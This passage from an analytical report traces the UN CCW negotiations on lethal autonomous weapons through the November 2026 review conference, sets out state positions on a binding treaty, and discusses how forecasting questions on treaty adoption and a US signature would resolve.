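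Some of the missing provisions were technical. France wanted more work on legal reviews of weapons modified after approval, on limits to how far a system can change its own mission parameters, and on testing. The United States agreed that reviews of modified weapons needed more time. Weapons that run on software change with every update, so a review of only the original version could soon be out of date.

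Campaigners called the result watered down but still wanted to use it. Human Rights Watch judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, which was sensible because the organisation had no better text to offer the CCW.

### How many states were ready to negotiate

According to Automated Decision Research, 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Of these, 46 had said so by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, partly through a statement from the African Group, and four more joined at the final session.

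These 76 states had endorsed versions of the text dating from May 2025 to the start of the final session, before the last cuts, so the count does not show that all of them endorsed the text the GGE adopted. Most of them probably still preferred negotiations to more discussion, but they may not all have wanted a treaty. The joint statement that Brazil delivered in 2025 called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying whether it should be binding, and some of the 76 had never explicitly supported a binding one.

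A separate count by the same monitors found 130 states in general support of a binding instrument. Support was weaker among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March session. Of these, 13 supported one, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty argue that new prohibitions would either repeat existing law or ban weapons that armed forces could use lawfully. Nobody in the GGE disputes that humanitarian law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians or that cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot meet those rules breaks the law, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

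Russia made this argument again in September 2026. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. India was concerned that regulation might stigmatise new technology and obstruct legitimate research. According to Creutz, governments are reluctant to give up autonomous weapons because the weapons can spare soldiers, react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams communications.

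Supporters of a treaty reply that states can agree that the law applies and still disagree about what it requires. The GGE's dispute over human control supports them, because governments that all accepted humanitarian law disagreed about whether it already requires such control. If each state decides this for itself, as Russia proposes, the same weapon could be lawful for one army and unlawful for another. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches".

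The United States proposed more expert work on how existing rules apply, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice, as a way to reduce the disagreement without committing to a treaty. This could help with technical questions such as software updates. But it gives a government no reason to accept an interpretation it dislikes, and a decade of similar work had not resolved the dispute about control.

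The argument that existing law is enough is much stronger against a protocol that would only restate current duties than against the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Humanitarian law allows attacks on enemy soldiers and does not forbid a machine from choosing which soldier to kill, so that ban would require new law. Supporters want the ban mainly for ethical reasons, so the removal of ethical considerations from the September text was a loss for them.

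The GGE left the disagreement unresolved. It recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group should continue. At the preparatory meeting, Austria and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate, while India wanted more time for deliberation and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States suggested a mandate of several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat the same discussions.

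## The November 2026 review conference and what it settled

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president said the CCW's November review conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The CCW's parties met in Geneva on Monday 16 November to decide what should follow the GGE's September text, and the week began with an argument about who could speak.

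### A week without an agenda

The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer, and observers have long been allowed to speak. The day before the opening, diplomats expected Russia to object to this practice and delay the substantive debate by a day or more, as Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute disrupted the first day, when Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

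The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a government can delay debate about a treaty without openly opposing it. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of the conference's final document. The parties adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working. They also dropped the opening part of the final declaration because they could not agree on it. The final document does not name the states that objected.

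The CCW already had procedural problems. Its previous annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings. Forecasts of a CCW protocol need to allow for the chance that meetings fail before delegates discuss autonomous weapons.

### What each group of states wanted

Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the four other states behind October's proposal wanted a binding protocol negotiated within a year. They argued that states should deal with the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also submitted a paper calling for urgent work on a binding instrument.

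Peru wanted two years of work towards a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 lists a proposal with the same aim and timetable, and with fifteen days of meetings a year, but does not name its sponsor. Britain, France and Germany were willing to start negotiations but wanted to leave the legal status of the result open.

In a working paper dated 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It repeated its view that autonomous functions can protect civilians, and said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. Russia resisted any binding rules.

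Support for a treaty grew during the week, or at least became more visible. Halfway through, the campaign coalition published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) excerpts a Swissinfo article that also reported nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban. That might have been enough support if the conference had decided by vote.

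### The decision on Saturday morning

Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) did not yet report an agreement on the afternoon of Friday 20 November, the last scheduled day. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted by Løvold. 日本時事新聞 dates the decision to 20 November.

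The mandate gives the GGE two years to write this instrument, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report, the group will recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

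The group's first two sessions are scheduled for 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. The chair will brief the parties' annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting. The group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed, or twenty days in total. The seven states had wanted twenty-five days in 2027 alone.

The outcome is close in substance to what Britain, France and Germany had proposed, but it omits the verb they used. The conference endorsed the elements that the GGE agreed in September under its previous mandate, and the group must now turn them into a complete text. But an opponent of a treaty can take part in all this work and then refuse to recommend a protocol in 2028.

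Russia and the United States both opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia, which fits Løvold's account of the last night. Swissinfo also names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and the American working paper leaves little doubt about its opposition. Even if Russia had accepted the word "negotiate", the talks would still have lacked American agreement to a treaty.

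### Progress or delay

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" for humanitarian disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called the outcome a significant achievement, but admitted that it could look disappointing because Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. She urged countries to start work the following Monday and aim for the strongest instrument they could get, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Tired negotiators told NPR in *Killer robots* (2026) that the deal was better than nothing and that UN disarmament talks could still produce a result.

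The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, though it saw a strong signal in the number of countries that wanted one. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said the outcome put the problem off for another two years (Associated Press, via ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

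The Swiss description is fair relative to the 2023 mandate, since a group told to write an instrument is further along than one told to list its possible contents. The campaigners' reading is more useful to a forecaster, because the chance of a treaty depends mainly on whether Russia and the United States will stop objecting to one, and nothing in the decision suggests that either has changed its position.

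### Forecasting questions that end in 2026

A question about a treaty by the end of 2026 could have resolved yes on any of several events, depending on its wording. None of them had happened by 5 December, and no scheduled meeting is likely to change that. The General Assembly has yet to hold its usual December vote on the latest resolution, but the resolution only calls on CCW parties to move to negotiations and does not open any itself.

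| Event by the end of 2026 | Outcome | Wording that would be open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| States mandate negotiations on a binding treaty | No | "Talks on an instrument", or "negotiations" with no mention of a binding result |
| States adopt a treaty | No | "Agree on international rules", since the conference endorsed the GGE's elements |
| States sign a treaty | No | None |
| The United States, Russia or China is bound by a treaty | No | None |

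The first row would cause the most trouble. Suppose a question asked whether the CCW would "agree to negotiate an international instrument on autonomous weapons". NO seems the better answer, because states considered the word "negotiate" and left it out because Russia refused it. There is still a case for YES, since 128 states will now spend two years drafting an instrument together, which most people would call negotiating. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) would help that case, but the parties' deliberate choice of words is better evidence of what they agreed than a headline is.

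But the verb "elaborate" does not decide the matter. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted it five years later. Everyone knew from the start that the committee was writing a treaty. The more important omission in Geneva is a commitment to a binding result, and a question that required such a commitment would clearly resolve NO.

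A question asking whether negotiations would *begin* by the end of 2026 would have to resolve NO, even on a generous reading, because the GGE does not meet under its new mandate until March 2027. The Associated Press describes Guterres's deadline as a deadline for launching negotiations, a milder target than the finished treaty he called for in 2023. States missed the milder target too, unless the November decision counts as a launch.

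### Adoption before 2029

The question that closes at the start of 2029 is whether an authoritative multilateral body will adopt a binding treaty on these weapons. Under the new mandate, the one obvious chance to do so is the parties' meeting in 2028. The GGE would have to finish a text by consensus and recommend a binding protocol, and the parties would have to adopt it by consensus at that same meeting. If they meet in November as usual, a two-month delay would be enough for the question to resolve NO. The United States did not expect even a first version of a non-binding document until the end of 2029.

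An open mandate can still produce a binding protocol. In December 2002 the parties to the CCW told their experts to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded and abandoned munitions, without saying whether it should be binding, and adopted a protocol less than a year later. Russia, China and the United States joined it. That protocol dealt mostly with clearing up after a war. It is much harder to get states to accept limits on how their armies may use their newest weapons, and the American government has argued against such limits in writing.

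If the General Assembly voted in December 2027 to convene negotiations outside the CCW, states would have about twelve months to finish a treaty before 2029. Twelve months was enough for the landmine and nuclear weapons treaties but not for the one on cluster munitions. Supporters would have to draft the resolution in autumn 2027, when the GGE would be only halfway through its mandate, and many would probably prefer to wait for its report. The November decision therefore makes a treaty outside the CCW less likely before 2029, even though it has strengthened the argument for moving the talks elsewhere.

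Questions about entry into force are less likely to resolve yes. The protocol on blinding lasers took 33 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in August 2031.

### Adoption by 2031

After a failure in 2028, states could extend the GGE's mandate, change it to a negotiating mandate, or take the subject elsewhere, and still have two or three years to finish a treaty before a 2031 deadline. The United States will also have a new president in January 2029, whose policy could differ.

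The next review conference is due in 2031, and these conferences normally take place in November or December. The Metaculus question on an American signature has its deadline at the start of that year, so it would miss the conference, while a question running to the end of the year would include it. If states had accepted the American timetable, the GGE would have reported months after the Metaculus question's deadline.

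States could also adopt a non-binding document in 2028, which would settle none of these questions. It would still be a real product of the mandate, and the United States would welcome it. It could make a treaty less likely for some years, because governments would say they needed time to see whether it worked. It could also give later negotiators a text to make binding. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger, but if the United States supported the document because it was not a treaty, that would be a reason to doubt that it would lead to one.

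### A treaty without the major powers

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called the result of the week in Geneva an empty agreement and asked frustrated states to move to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". He argued that disarmament talks have succeeded before in times of great hostility between states.

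Enough states seem to support negotiating a treaty. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the First Committee's October resolution calling for negotiations, and nine states, including China, abstained. History also supports the ICRC's argument, in its advocacy paper, that treaties have successfully banned or restricted other weapons, and that rules work best before a weapon is in wide use.

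Such a treaty could influence countries that stayed out. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Then in 2024 it supplied them to Ukraine. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since withdrawn from the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. The stigma against the mines weakened once governments thought they needed them.

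That is a bad sign for a ban on autonomous weapons, because armies increasingly want these weapons. A country that gave up drones able to work under jamming could be at a disadvantage in battle against an enemy that kept them. Breaches would also be harder to prove. A buried mine is physical evidence, but the same drone may be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software, and investigators who find the wreckage may be unable to tell which it was.

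日本時事新聞 points out that if Japan joined a protocol without China, North Korea and Russia, it would accept limits that its neighbours had not. In 2024 the Japanese government said it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and considered it important that countries with advanced technology take part. A treaty made up mostly of countries like Austria, which has no such neighbours and may lose little by joining first, would restrain few of the armies likely to use the weapons.

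A better argument from supporters is that a treaty binding several countries able to build or buy the weapons could affect exports and the plans of medium-sized armed forces, even if it did not restrict Russian or American drones. Stop Killer Robots noted that some of the countries behind Brazil's 2025 joint statement had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, and called this significant for a future treaty's impact.

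In a working paper for the GGE, the ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. After the group adopted its final text, the ICRC observed that delegates had confirmed only general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions. A protocol based on that text might attract Russia and the United States because it would impose no new obligations on them. States may have to choose between a strict treaty without the major powers and a weak one with them, and it is not clear that the weak one would protect more people.

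For the next few years, a treaty without the major powers would probably change little in the wars where these weapons matter most. The case for one is stronger over a longer period, because later governments would have an existing treaty to join. It is unclear, though, whether anyone will start negotiating one. In 2021, after the previous review conference failed to open negotiations, UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, already saw conditions like those that had produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Five years later, no group of governments had opened its own negotiations.

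### Why an American signature is a separate question

This dispute matters a great deal to whether *any* treaty will exist, but it hardly affects the Metaculus question on whether the United States will sign one, which stood at 5% in October 2025. The route most likely to produce a treaty is also the one on which the United States is least likely to sign.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a treaty negotiated outside the CCW a 10% chance of opening for signature before 2031, and gives the United States a 1% chance of then signing it. That route adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of a US signature. If the forecaster becomes convinced that frustrated states will leave the CCW and raises the 10% to 40%, the route adds 0.4 points, and a forecast rounded to the nearest whole percent might not change.

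Evidence about American policy would matter much more. The working paper of 4 November and the vote against the First Committee's resolution both suggest that the present government would not sign, so they are reasons to lower a forecast. If a new administration accepted the principle of binding rules in 2029, that would be a reason to raise it. Even then, the United States would probably negotiate in the CCW, and states join CCW protocols without signing them.
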